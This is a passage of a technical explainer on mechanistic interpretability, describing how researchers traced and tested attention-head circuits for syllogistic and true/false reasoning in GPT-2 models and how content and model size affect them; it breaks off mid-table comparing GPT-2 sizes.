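# How circuits for logical reasoning change with language model size

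## Circuits, patching and the controlled reasoning test

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, but nobody writes down how those numbers turn a question into an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out by looking inside the network and intervening on it. Much of the field's work concerns circuits. A circuit is the small set of a model's parts that carries out one task.

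Logic is a good subject for this work because the right answer depends only on the form of the argument. "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C" is valid whatever the letters stand for. But a language model also learns about the world from its training text, and that knowledge could influence its answer. Researchers have traced circuits for syllogisms like this one, and for propositional logic (rules such as "A or B implies C"), in models from 70 million to 27 billion parameters. This range raises the question of whether larger models use the same circuits as smaller ones. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) hypothesize in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* that world knowledge affects the reasoning more strongly as models grow.

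### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. In the syllogism above, each capital letter is one token. The model turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

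The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and the layers communicate only through it. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream after a given layer is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. The methods below are possible because a researcher can remove or swap one part's contribution to this sum.

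Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention head copies information from some token positions to others. It computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each position up to it, then puts most weight on, or "attends" to, the positions whose keys best match the query. It also computes a "value" at each position, mixes the values by weight and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. A head can copy with the sign reversed, which lowers the score of the token it attends to. The syllogism circuit depends on a head of this sort. GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears often below, has 384 heads.

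The MLP layer processes each position separately and moves no information between them. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention heads mainly route and combine information, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve facts. But we can't cleanly assign the form of an argument to the heads and world knowledge to the MLP layers. For example, when an MLP layer retrieves a fact at the word "pilots", a head still has to carry that fact to the end of the sentence.

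### Finding a circuit by patching

The usual definition of a circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They treated the model as a graph, with its parts as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their example was a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kim and colleagues explicitly require a circuit to be both necessary and sufficient for the model's performance on the task.

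Activation patching is the main tool for finding parts of the model that may belong to a circuit. An activation is any internal value the model computes on the way to its answer, such as the output of one attention head at one position.

1. **Clean run.** The researcher gives the model "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", stores its activations, and records how strongly it prefers C, the correct answer, to B. B is the natural wrong answer, since the model can produce it by repeating the first premise.
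2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher changes the prompt so that the inference breaks. Kim and colleagues replaced the second B with a new letter, which gives, for instance, "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are". Nothing now connects A to C, and B is the better answer.
3. **Patched run.** The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but this time the researcher overwrites one activation with its stored value from the clean run. Everything later in the network recomputes from there.
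4. **Score.** The researcher measures how far the answer has moved back towards C, and then repeats the patched run for the next head or position.

Preference is measured by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the chosen wrong answer. This equals the natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability divided by the wrong answer's, so a logit difference of 3 means that the correct answer is about 20 times as probable as the wrong one. The following example uses invented numbers.

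| Run (invented numbers) | Logit of C | Logit of B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted | 11.5 | 12.5 | −1.0 |
| Corrupted, with one head's clean output patched in | 12.5 | 11.5 | 1.0 |

A common score divides the distance recovered by the distance lost: (1.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.5. This head restores half of the preference for C that the model lost. A score near 0 would mean that the head makes little or no difference here, and a negative score would mean that it pushes the model towards B.

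The patch would also give 0.5 if it left C at 11.5 and lowered B to 10.5. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this case because a patch that simply damages the model also tends to lower whichever answer had the highest logit. This makes the result ambiguous for syllogisms, where a head that really does suppress B has the same effect. The remedy is to look at the two logits separately.

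They still prefer the logit difference to the alternatives. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so it misses components that each contribute a little. Probability responds unevenly to changes in the logits, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The choice of metric can change what a study finds. When Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, the last token of the subject looked considerably more important under probability than under the logit difference.

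The choice of corrupted prompt matters at least as much, because patching can only find parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Changing the second B points to the parts that handle the link between the premises. Kim and colleagues also replaced all the letters at once while keeping the form, which points to the parts that carry particular letters to the end of the prompt. Two studies that corrupt their prompts differently may therefore report different heads for the same model.

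Patching can also run in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean activations they replace are necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the answer requires two heads together, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If the two heads are backups for each other, restoring either one is enough, and corrupting only one does no harm.

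Ordinary patching also cannot show whether a head acts on the answer directly or through another head, because patching a head affects everything after it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. The researcher changes a head's output only along the route to one chosen receiver, and stops the change from travelling through any other head on the way. They can then trace which heads feed into which by starting at the answer and working backwards.

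### Testing a circuit by ablation

Once patching has produced a list of heads, researchers have to check it, usually by mean ablation, which replaces a part's output with its average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues found that the simpler method of setting the output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the average as a baseline. Mean ablation keeps information that is constant across the prompts and removes information that varies. For a head that carries a letter in a syllogism, mean ablation would keep the information that some letter belongs there but remove which letter it is.

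A circuit is necessary if ablating it harms performance, and sufficient if ablating the rest of the model does not. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures sufficiency on a scale from 0, the performance of the fully ablated model, to 1, the performance of the intact model.

The tests support somewhat weaker claims than the terms "sufficient" and "necessary" suggest. Kim and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so "sufficient" in their work means sufficient with all the MLP layers, and any facts stored there, intact. Backup heads complicate tests of necessity. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that take over a function only after researchers ablate the heads that normally perform it, which makes the original heads look less important than they are.

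A circuit can also pass both tests and still not be very specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and whole MLP layers for six tasks, including Boolean logic, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating an equally large random set of parts. But with one discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, and with another method by 5.4 points more. A comparison with random sets, which is now common practice, doesn't reveal this. Showing that a circuit is specific to logic requires evidence about what its individual heads do.

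### One form, three contents

A syllogism has two premises, a conclusion and three terms. The middle term, B in the running example, appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. To test whether a model follows the form or the content, Kim and colleagues kept the form fixed and changed only the terms.

| Version | Premises | Correct ending | Wrong ending (middle term) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | All A are B. All B are C. | all A are C | all A are B |
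| Belief-consistent (true premises) | All men are humans. All humans are mortal. | all men are mortal | all men are humans |
| Belief-inconsistent (false premises) | All pilots are people. All people are blond. | all pilots are blond | all pilots are people |

All three arguments are valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Validity depends only on an argument's form, so a valid argument can have a false conclusion, as the one about blond pilots does. An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion, as in this example from *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025): "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore, some dogs are canines."

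Kim and colleagues used 90 prompts per version, all 15 tokens long, so that each position has the same role in every prompt. The control is good but not perfect, because words differ from letters not only in believability but also in how common they are and how often they occur together. The role of the wrong ending also varies between versions. In the table, "all men are humans" is just as true as "all men are mortal", so belief gives no clear reason to prefer the correct answer. In another version, "all pilots are people" is true and the correct ending is false, so belief favours the wrong answer.

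Bertolazzi and colleagues instead ask models to judge whether a complete argument is valid, and the researchers group the arguments by whether the conclusion is true, not the premises. Their test can detect a model accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is true. The completion task cannot detect this error because all of its arguments are valid. Because the designs differ, their accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

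### What "changes with size" can mean

Model size here means the number of parameters. When a study reports that a circuit does or does not change with size, it may be talking about any of several things:

- the algorithm, meaning the steps that lead from the prompt to the answer;
- the roles of the heads, such as copying a term to the last position or suppressing one;
- the number of heads that share a role;
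- their depth, meaning how far up the stack of layers they sit.

A model's algorithm and the components that implement it can vary independently. A larger model might run the same algorithm as a smaller one but use three heads where the smaller model uses one. Barez and colleagues draw a related distinction between weak universality, where models converge on similar algorithms but encode them differently, and strong universality, where their internal representations also converge. They consider the evidence for weak universality better. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of propositional logic, reports in its abstract "analogous but not identical mechanisms" in three models, including two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

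Comparing head counts and layer depths across models also requires a common scale. According to Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024), the 9-billion-parameter model has 42 layers of 16 heads (672 heads), and the 27-billion-parameter model has 46 layers of 32 heads (1,472 heads). A circuit of 20 heads would be 3% of the heads in the smaller model and 1.4% in the larger. Depending on the research question, that could count as the same circuit or a sparser one.

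### Measuring reliance on world knowledge

The most direct way to measure whether content affects a model's answers is to compare its accuracy when belief and logic agree with its accuracy when they conflict. If accuracy is higher when they agree, content is affecting the answers. Psychologists and AI researchers call this a content effect, and a later section gives a formula for it. The symbolic version, which involves little or no belief, serves as a baseline. Measuring the accuracy gap requires only the model's answers, so it can't show what inside the model causes the effect. The gap also disappears when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, even if content still influences its internal processing.

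A causal measure tests whether the heads in the circuit for letters are enough to restore performance on words. If they are, the model may be solving both versions in the same way. If they aren't, other heads must be contributing. Those heads may carry world knowledge, or they may just handle ordinary nouns. Kim and colleagues added a more specific check by replacing the subject of the syllogism (such as "men") with another word. The subject doesn't affect whether the predicate or the middle term is the right ending, so any systematic change in the logit difference points to associations between particular words.

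The last measure compares how the model represents validity and truth. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average activation when a model answers "valid" and subtracted the average when it answers "invalid", which gives a direction in the space of activations. They did the same for "true" and "false" and measured how closely the two directions align. Strong overlap suggests that the model does not fully separate validity from truth. Some overlap might arise because both tasks have two possible answers, so they needed unrelated two-answer tasks as a control.

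None of the three can stand in for the others. A model could have heavily overlapping representations and still answer nearly everything correctly.

### Why sizes are hard to compare

Published model families rarely come close to varying only in size. Google trained the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 on 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens respectively. It trained the two smaller models by distillation, in which a model learns to match the output probabilities of a larger one, and the largest by ordinary next-token prediction. Each attention head has 256 dimensions in the two smaller models and 128 in the largest. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also lists more training data for larger models, from 2 trillion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model to 14 trillion for the 27-billion one. If the largest model knows more about the world and uses that knowledge more, its size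 and its additional training data are both possible reasons.

Accuracy is also a confounder, because larger models usually solve more of the problems. A circuit is by definition what produces good performance on a task, so a small model that gets most syllogisms wrong may have no working circuit for them. Patching will then show whatever the model does instead. If that differs from the circuit of a larger model that solves the task, the difference could reflect accuracy rather than a change in how models reason as they grow.

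## The syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium

Kim and colleagues traced their syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. They posted the study as a preprint in 2024 and published it in 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They chose GPT-2 Medium as a compromise between size and performance, since GPT-2 Small does much worse on these syllogisms. They searched for the circuit using only syllogisms with letters as terms, then tested it on real words and in other models.

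Every prompt in the search has the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which logicians call Barbara. Kim and colleagues drew 15 sets of three capital letters at random and wrote six prompts per set, one for each order of the letters, for a total of 90. The reordering matters because the alphabet appears often in a language model's training data, so the model might predict C after A and B for reasons unrelated to logic.

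An answer counts as correct if the model gives the end term (C) a higher probability than the middle term (B). Other tokens are ignored, so random guessing would score 50%. GPT-2 Medium, whose circuit is described below, answers 67% of the prompts correctly.

### Four phases

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 16 heads each. Head 11.10 is head 10 in layer 11, counting both from zero. Kim and colleagues divide the circuit into four phases.

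| Phase | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Long induction | 9.9, 11.1, 12.1 | Copy B from the first premise to the last position |
| Duplication | 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2 | Bring information about the first B to the second B |
| Suppression | 11.10 | Attends to the second B and writes a signal against B at C's position |
| Mover | 14.14, 15.14, 18.12, 19.1 and others | Carry information about the terms to the last position |

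The phases follow the order of the explanation, first an error and then its correction, rather than the order of the layers. The duplication heads are in layers 5 to 7, earlier than the heads that make the error.

### Repeating the first premise

The prompt ends in "A are". In the first premise, B follows these words, so a model that simply continues repeated text will answer B.

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Here, matching only the token "are" would be ambiguous, because B follows it in the first premise and C follows it in the second. The heads have to match the pair "A are", which is why Kim and colleagues call this phase long induction. This requires each position to hold some information about the tokens before it. Heads in lower layers that copy from the previous token,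 such as 8.1, supply that information.

Heads 9.9, 11.1 and 12.1 attend strongly from the last position to the first B, and restoring their clean outputs moves the answer towards B. Patching the whole residual stream at the last position gives similar results, with the restored information favouring B from about layer 10 and starting to favour C only from about layer 14. The matching of the pair "A are" is less certain because Kim and colleagues infer it from the heads' attention patterns.

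The paper numbers one of these heads 11.1 in its list of mover heads and in the appendix on how they were selected, but 11.11 in the passage on long induction. The correct number is probably 11.1.

### Gathering the repeated middle term

The repetition of B connects A to C. Four induction heads (5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2) detect this repetition at the second B.

From the second B, the four heads attend to the token just after the first B, which is the full stop. Induction heads normally do this, because they attend to positions whose previous token matches the current one. In ordinary text, they would then copy the full stop. But the full stop's position probably also holds information about the first B, put there by a previous-token head. The four heads can copy this information to the second B's position, which then contains information about both occurrences.

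Kim and colleagues found these heads by path patching backwards from head 11.10, then checked by hand that they had the attention patterns of induction heads. The role of these heads also explains why replacing the second B with a new letter has such an effect. If the second premise is "All D are C", there is no earlier D for the heads to match.

### Suppressing the middle term

Using patching with the middle-term corruption, Kim and colleagues found two heads, 11.10 and 19.1, whose clean outputs move the answer towards C. When they patched the residual stream, the relevant information was at the second B in the lower layers and at C's position in the higher layers. The shift occurs at about the layer of head 11.10, which suggests that this head moves the information.

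The attention weights weakly support this. The second B receives the most attention from C's position, with an average weight of 0.15 and a spread of 0.07. Uniform attention over the nine tokens up to that point would give each 0.11.

The better evidence comes from the head's weights. Kim and colleagues multiplied four matrices:

W_E · W_V · W_O · W_U

W_E turns a token into a vector, W_V and W_O determine what the head takes from that vector and adds to the residual stream, and W_U turns the result into logits. Multiplying these matrices gives a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry shows how much attending to the row's token changes the logit of the column's token. A head that copies has positive numbers on the diagonal, because attending to a token raises that token's logit. For the 26 capital letters, head 11.10 has a clear negative diagonal, so attending to a letter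 lowers that letter's logit.

This result comes from the weights alone, so it doesn't depend on the choice of prompts. It is approximate because it leaves out layer normalisation (a rescaling step before each layer) and treats the head as if it received the original token vectors, although eleven layers have already added to them.

Head 11.10 writes its signal at C's position, in the middle of the prompt, but the model produces its answer at the end, so something has to carry the signal there. The patching result shows that the head's output reaches the answer. Later heads may carry it, as Kim and colleagues suggest. This is plausible because the heads that copy C to the end read from the position where 11.10 has written. But Kim and colleagues traced the head's inputs more directly than what happens to its output.

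### Carrying the terms to the end

A mover head carries information about a term to the last position. To find these heads, Kim and colleagues replaced all the letters in the prompt at once, giving, for example, "All D are E. All E are F. Therefore, all D are". They still compared the original C with the original B.

Because both prompts have the same structure, each head attends to nearly the same positions in both. Almost all the difference lies in the values, the information that the head copies from those positions. Kim and colleagues could therefore patch a head's values one position at a time to see where its information came from. They summarised the result in one number:

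PPD = |S[p]| − |S[m₁] + S[m₂]|

S[p] is the patching score for C's position, and S[m₁] and S[m₂] are the scores for the two Bs. The positional patching difference is positive if the head's effect comes mainly from C and negative if it comes mainly from B. Combining its sign with the sign of the head's overall score gives four groups of heads. Kim and colleagues kept only the nine heads, out of 384, whose overall effect, in either direction, exceeded the average by more than two standard deviations.

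| Effect on the answer | Information mainly from C | Information mainly from B |
|---|---|---|
| Towards C | Copy C: 14.14, 15.14, 18.12 | Suppress B: 19.1 |
| Towards B | Suppress C: none | Copy B: 9.9, 11.1, 12.1, 17.2, 23.10 |

Five of the nine heads push towards the wrong answer, including the three from the first phase. One of the five, 23.10, is in the last layer, so the model is still adding evidence for B just before it answers. Given these five heads, an accuracy of only 67% is not surprising.

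The count of nine heads depends on the cutoff, which depends on how widely the scores vary in a given model. The same rule could therefore return more or fewer heads in a larger model even if the underlying algorithm were the same.

### Ablating the circuit and changing the wording

Counting head 8.1, Kim and colleagues identify 15 heads, about 4% of the model's total. To test whether the circuit is necessary, they mean-ablated its heads one after another, starting from the last layers, and the preference for C fell consistently. To test whether it is sufficient, they ablated the other heads and added the circuit's heads back from the lower layers to the higher ones. With the whole circuit in place, the average logit difference returned to the intact model's level.

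This is a strong result for so few heads, but a circuit could match the model's average logit difference while preferring C on a somewhat different set of prompts.

They also tested whether the circuit depended on the exact wording by replacing the letters with numbers and, in a separate test, changing "All ... are" to "Each ... is". The circuit remained necessary and sufficient in both tests. With real words it was still necessary, but it did not restore performance when the premises were false (see the next section).

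### The fifteen valid forms

Barbara is one of 15 forms of syllogism that are valid even if one of the terms applies to nothing. The others use "some", "no" and "not", or put the terms in a different order. Kim and colleagues ran the Barbara circuit on all of them.

| Form | Premises | Correct ending | Accuracy | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datisi | Some B are A. All B are C. | some A are C | 0.84 | yes | yes |
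| Disamis | All B are A. Some B are C. | some A are C | 0.68 | yes | yes |
| Dimaris | All B are A. Some C are B. | some A are C | 0.68 | yes | yes |
| Barbara | All A are B. All B are C. | all A are C | 0.67 | yes | yes |
| Celarent | All A are B. No B are C. | no A are C | 0.59 | yes | no |
| Fresison | Some B are A. No C are B. | some A are not C | 0.53 | yes | no |
| Ferison | Some B are A. No B are C. | some A are not C | 0.53 | yes | no |
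| Darii | Some A are B. All B are C. | some A are C | 0.43 | yes | yes |
| Baroco | Some A are not B. All C are B. | some A are not C | 0.24 | no | no |
| Camenes | No B are A. All C are B. | no A are C | 0.24 | no | no |
| Bocardo | All B are A. Some B are not C. | some A are not C | 0.22 | yes | no |
| Ferio | Some A are B. No B are C. | some A are not C | 0.18 | yes | no |
| Festino | Some A are B. No C are B. | some A are not C | 0.09 | no | no |
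| Cesare | All A are B. No C are B. | no A are C | 0.08 | no | no |
| Camestres | No A are B. All C are B. | no A are C | 0.04 | no | no |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the circuit is necessary and sufficient for every form on which the model reaches 60% accuracy. This holds for their results, but only narrowly. The circuit isn't sufficient for Celarent, which would have reached 60% if the model had answered one more of the 90 prompts correctly.

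A rule based on negation fits the table better than one based on accuracy. The circuit is sufficient for all five forms without a "no" or a "not", and for none of the ten forms that have one. Darii, with an accuracy of 0.43, fits this rule but is an exception to any rule based on accuracy. So the circuit seems to cover affirmative syllogisms, whether or not the model is good at them. The ablations left the MLP layers intact, so the circuit must be missing at least some attention heads that the negative forms need.

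The lowest scores are also far below 50%. On Camestres, the model prefers B on 96% of the prompts, so it isn't guessing. Copying from the premises explains a good deal of this. A Camestres prompt ends in "no A are", and its first premise is "No A are B", so copying that premise gives B. Accuracy is 0.24 or lower in all four forms whose premises both end in B (Baroco, Festino, Cesare and Camestres). It is highest in Datisi, where "A are" never occurs in the premises and the model has no such phrase to continue. Copying doesn't explain the result for Bocardo, where the only letter that follows "are not" in the premises is C, the correct answer, but the model still scores only 0.22.

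In Barbara, head 11.10 brings information about the second B to C's position. It can't do this in Dimaris, because the second premise is "Some C are B", which puts C before the second B, and an attention head in GPT-2 can only take information from the current position and earlier ones. Yet the circuit passes both tests on Dimaris. The same heads evidently matter for both forms, but they can't be carrying out exactly the same steps. Similarly, when a study reports that two models or tasks share a circuit, the shared heads may not be carrying out the same steps in each.

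### Does correcting a copying error count as reasoning?

Kim and colleagues describe the circuit as correcting an internal error. The model starts to repeat the first premise, detects that B has occurred twice, and suppresses B. They call this a content-independent reasoning mechanism but say that it involves no "generalisable and abstract logical primitives", meaning that they found no component that represents a rule such as "if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C".

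There is still a case for calling this reasoning, even if the mechanism doesn't resemble formal logic. The circuit works for arbitrary letters and for numbers. It also responds to the link between the premises that makes the argument valid, since breaking that link moves the answer back towards B.

However, the model could also answer correctly by following a much simpler rule and choosing the letter that has occurred only once. In all 15 forms, A and B have each occurred twice and C once by the end of the prompt. The rule resembles the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small's circuit for names, which suppresses whichever name has already occurred twice. GPT-2 Medium doesn't follow even this rule consistently, since it doesn't do well on Camestres.

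The tests so far can't separate the two interpretations. Changing "All" to "Each" leaves the argument valid, so it doesn't reveal whether the circuit depends on the quantifier. A better test would be "Some A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are". The letters are in the same order as in Barbara, but no conclusion about A and C follows. If head 11.10 suppressed B just as strongly there, it would be responding to repetition rather than logic. The poor results on negative forms already suggest this. On balance, the paper's cautious description seems right that the circuit tracks a pattern of repeated terms that happens to coincide with validity in Barbara.

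### True/false syllogisms in GPT-2 Small

It is unclear how much of this circuit applies to syllogisms in general and how much is specific to this prompt format. In *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms*, Saraipour and Zhang (2025) studied a different format in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Their prompts assign truth values to statements and ask the model for a missing truth value, so the answer is always "true" or "false". They used 500 prompts for each of three tasks.

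The simple task is to complete "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is" with "true". GPT-2 Small does this well, with an average logit difference of 1.86, which makes the correct answer about 6.4 times as probable as the wrong one. Five heads (7.2, 9.1, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.4), which Saraipour and Zhang call truth heads, attend to the truth value in the prompt and copy it to the end. On their own, these heads give a logit difference of 1.93, slightly more than the whole model's. The paper gives the number of heads needed to recover 90% of performance as three in one place and five in another. The MLP layers have almost no direct effect on the answer.

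The opposite task is harder because the answer, "false", isn't in the prompt: "Statement A and Statement B are opposites. Statement A is true. Statement B is". The average logit difference is 1.21. The important heads now include 7.3, 8.10, 9.7, 10.7 and 11.10, which attend to "true" and lower its score. (This 11.10 is unrelated to the head with the same number in GPT-2 Medium.) The model must also raise the score of "false", which Saraipour and Zhang attribute to the MLP layers. Ablating those layers hurts performance considerably, and a circuit of five heads and four MLP layers recovers about 85% of the model's performance.

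Their most detailed analysis of this step gives a less clear result. After head 10.7, "true" is among the tokens with the lowest scores. After the MLP layer that follows, both "true" and "false" are among the highest. So the MLP layer promotes the missing answer, but it also restores the one that the head has just suppressed. The model negates "true" more reliably than "false". When the prompt contains "false", the model often repeats it, so part of its success may come from a general preference for "false".

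Head 10.7 makes the correct answer less likely in the simple task, and ablating it improves performance there, but the same behaviour helps in the opposite task.

The third task is the simple one with a distracting statement, "Statement C is false", inserted before the unfinished last sentence. The prompt then contains both truth values, and the model has to choose between them. Of the three tasks, this one is closest to the letter syllogisms, where B and C are both available, and its circuit is also the most similar. Heads in the lowest layer detect repeated statement names, and induction heads 5.1 and 5.5 link the last line to an earlier premise. Both groups feed later heads that act on the truth values, mostly by attending to the wrong one. Some of these later heads suppress the wrong value, but others, such as 8.8, promote it, so here too some heads work against the correct answer.

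The mechanism a model needs seems to depend on where the answer can come from. If the prompt contains only one candidate, copying is enough. If it contains two, the model must also suppress the wrong one. If it doesn't contain the answer, the MLP layers have to help produce it. Kim and colleagues' task always has the answer in the prompt, which may be one reason an account based on attention heads explains as much of the model's behavior as it does.

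Studies also differ in what they mean by "negation". *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) studied ordinary negation in sentences and located GPT-2 Small's handling of it in layers 4 to 6, especially heads 5.11 and 4.4. None of the negative heads in the true/false study are in those layers. Ablating the heads identified in the 2026 paper made the model less sensitive to negation on that paper's own prompts but slightly more sensitive on another dataset, so these heads may not handle negation in general either.

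Saraipour and Zhang also ran the simple and opposite tasks on four larger models. These are the average logit differences.

| Model | Simple task | Opposite task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (0.1 billion parameters) | 1.86 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | −0.44 | −0.18 |
| Pythia (1.4 billion) | 1.01 | 2.11 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.11 | 2.61 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 0.53 | 1.53 |

GPT-2 XL looks much worse than GPT-2 Small on the simple task and much better on the opposite task. A general shift away from repeating what the prompt contains could explain both changes, because the correct answer is the truth value in the prompt in the simple task and the other truth value in the opposite task. The two scores add up to about the same total in both models (3.07 and 2.72), so GPT-2 XL may distinguish the tasks about as well as GPT-2 Small but copy from the prompt less often.

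In the larger models, the MLP layers again matter for the opposite task and hardly at all for the simple one, except in Pythia, where they matter little for either. The negative heads change more. In all the larger models except Pythia, the heads that contribute most to the opposite task are no longer the ones that suppress the truth value in the prompt. The authors call these results exploratory, and Llama prefers the wrong answer on both tasks, so it may have no working circuit to compare. GPT-2 XL is the most useful comparison because it belongs to the same family as GPT-2 Small. It is thirteen times larger and has the same division of labour between attention heads and MLP layers, but the roles of the individual heads are different.

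## World knowledge and model size in the syllogism circuit

Kim and colleagues tested whether the letter circuit also explains GPT-2 Medium's answers when the terms are real words, and looked for similar circuits in models of other sizes. From these results, they hypothesized that world knowledge affects the reasoning more as models grow. However, none of the models has more than about 1.5 billion parameters, and they examined how real words change the mechanism only in GPT-2 Medium.

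### Where the words came from

The words come from GenericsKB, a database of general statements, each with a truth score. Kim and colleagues took sentences of the form "A are B" with the highest score and joined pairs in which the second sentence starts with the word that ends the first. "Pilots are people" and "People are blond" would make such a pair. They dropped every term longer than one token to keep all prompts the same length. GPT-4 then sorted the arguments by whether all their premises were true, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand.

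The list of true sentences probably produced false premises because of the word "all". "People are blond" can pass as a loose statement about some people, but "All people are blond" is false. Many of the false premises are therefore probably exaggerations rather than absurdities like "All people are triangles", and their words may well occur together in ordinary text. A model that has learned only loose associations between words might treat them much like true premises.

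The true and false sets also contain different words. The 90 prompts with true premises have 70 different middle terms, while the 90 with false premises have 35, so each middle term in the false set appears in about 2.6 prompts on average. The middle term is the wrong answer, so a general tendency to produce a common noun like "people" affects every prompt where that noun is the middle term. A difference in accuracy between the two sets could therefore come from the words rather than the truth of the premises.

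### The letter circuit with real words

Ablating the letter circuit harmed GPT-2 Medium's performance whether the premises were true or false. So the circuit is also necessary when the terms are meaningful words, and the model doesn't switch to an entirely separate mechanism for them.

In the sufficiency test, which ablated all the other attention heads, the circuit largely restored performance on true premises. On false premises, adding the circuit's heads back raised the logit difference, but not to the intact model's level. Kim and colleagues suggest that other heads encode belief biases and contribute when the premises are false.

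The direction of the shortfall doesn't fit this explanation very well. If the missing heads favoured believable conclusions, they would push the model towards the wrong ending ("all pilots are people") when the premises are false, so ablating them should raise the logit difference above the intact model's. It stayed below, so on balance the missing heads seem to help the model reach the logically correct but factually false conclusion.

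These heads could still carry another kind of world knowledge, such as an association between people and hair colour that makes "blond" more likely. They could also handle nouns but not letters. It isn't obvious why only the false premises would need such heads, but the two sets contain different words, so this explanation remains possible. The ablated heads may also have supplied inputs to the circuit's own heads, in which case part of the shortfall is indirect.

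Kim and colleagues also repeated their search for mover heads with words instead of letters, and found a more complex and noisier pattern. Extra heads that carry knowledge would produce this pattern, but so would the greater variety of the prompts. The letter prompts use 26 tokens that all play similar roles in text, while the true set alone has 87 different subjects. A head that copies some nouns more strongly than others would look noisy even if the mechanism were the same.

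### Changing only the subject

A more specific test is to change only the subject, which should not affect the answer. Replacing "men" with "dogs" in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal" makes the first premise false, but "mortal" is still the correct ending. Kim and colleagues measured how much such a change lowered the logit difference in GPT-2 Medium.

| Terms | Average fall | Spread (±) | Fall relative to baseline | 95% interval for the average fall |
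|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.66 | 1.27 | 299.96% | 0.40 to 0.92 |
| Letters | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.35% | −0.13 to 0.13 |

The intervals in the last column assume that the spread is a standard deviation, which describes how much individual prompts vary. The uncertainty of the average is much smaller. With 90 independent prompts it is 1.27 divided by the square root of 90, or about 0.13, so the fall of 0.66 is about five times its standard error and is very unlikely to be chance. (If 1.27 were itself a standard error, the result would be indistinguishable from zero.)

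The spread does show that the effect is inconsistent. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, a new subject made the model *more* likely to prefer the correct ending on about 30% of the word prompts. The average effect is also smaller than "299.96%" sounds. A fall of 0.66 roughly halves the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one. The percentage is high because the baseline is low. It implies that the average logit difference with words was only about 0.22 before the change and about −0.44 after it, which is a mild preference for the middle term.

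The zero for letters is weaker evidence than it looks. Kim and colleagues drew the original letters at random. If they drew the replacements the same way, a new letter is as likely to help as to harm, so the average change should be close to zero even in a model that responds strongly to particular letters. Replacing a word may break up a familiar pair, because the original subject belongs with the middle term, as "pilots" belongs with "people". Letters form no such pairs, apart from neighbours in the alphabet.

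The spreads, which make a fairer comparison, suggest that the choice of subject matters about twice as much for words as for letters. This is good evidence that content influences GPT-2 Medium's answers, but it doesn't show where in the model the influence arises, because the test compares only the outputs for two prompts. Kim and colleagues attribute the influence to additional attention heads, but the MLP layers could also contribute. Their figure for words doesn't separate true premises from false ones.

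### Four sizes of GPT-2

OpenAI trained all four sizes of GPT-2 on the same collection of web pages. That makes them a better test of the effect of size than the Gemma models, whose training data grows with the number of parameters. Kim and colleagues expected models with the same training data to share their core mechanisms.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 12 | 144 |
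| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 24 | 384 |
| GPT-2 Large | 762 million | 36 | 720 |
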